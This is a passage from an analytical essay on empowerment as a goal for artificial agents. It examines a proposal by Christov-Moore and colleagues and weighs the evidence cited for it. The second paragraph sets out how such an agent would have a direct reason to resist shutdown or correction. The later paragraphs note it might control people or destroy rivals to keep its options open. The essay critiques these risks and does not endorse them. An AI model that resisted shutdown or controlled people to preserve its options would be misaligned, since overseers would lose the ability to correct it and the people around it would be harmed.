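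In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states an agent can bring about. An agent that can bring about 8 states has 3 bits of empowerment, one that can bring about 16 has 4, and a dead agent has none. Each doubling adds one bit, so further options become less valuable but never worthless, much like extra income in Killingsworth's surveys. The capacity to maintain body temperature has no best level, even though the temperature itself does.

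Pihlakas's agent is supposed to rest once it is within bounds, while the agent proposed by Christov-Moore and colleagues keeps improving its ability to stay there. Its goal is to keep its options open, which is a by-product of other goals in the power-seeking theorems. Shutdown would leave it with no options, so it has a direct reason to avoid being shut down. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that their agent might resist shutdown or correction, but they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous.

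They expect that the drive to persist will lead an agent to care for others. Other agents can expand or limit its future options, and cooperation often makes more possible than conflict. An agent that is unsure of its own boundaries may also come to treat reliable partners as part of itself and protect their options along with its own.

This route to care is fragile because the agent has reason to protect partners only while it needs them. It might also increase its empowerment by controlling them, since people who obey are more reliable than people who argue. Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect the agent to be cautious about irreversible actions, because these tend to reduce its options. But destroying a rival is irreversible too, and could leave the agent with more options.

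Christov-Moore and colleagues outline their framework without testing it, and cite experiments by others as support. In one, two agents each had to maintain their own internal balance to survive. An agent that could only observe its partner's needs did not help. Agents helped only when the researchers made the partner's deviations part of the helper's own drive. In another experiment, an agent that maximized the variety of its possible futures gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move around more, but the researchers had included the pet's states in the agent's representation. Both results suggest that designers can build in concern for others, but neither shows that it arises from vulnerability alone. The helper in the first experiment also didn't need empowerment, because it was reducing deviations from set points, both its own and its partner's.
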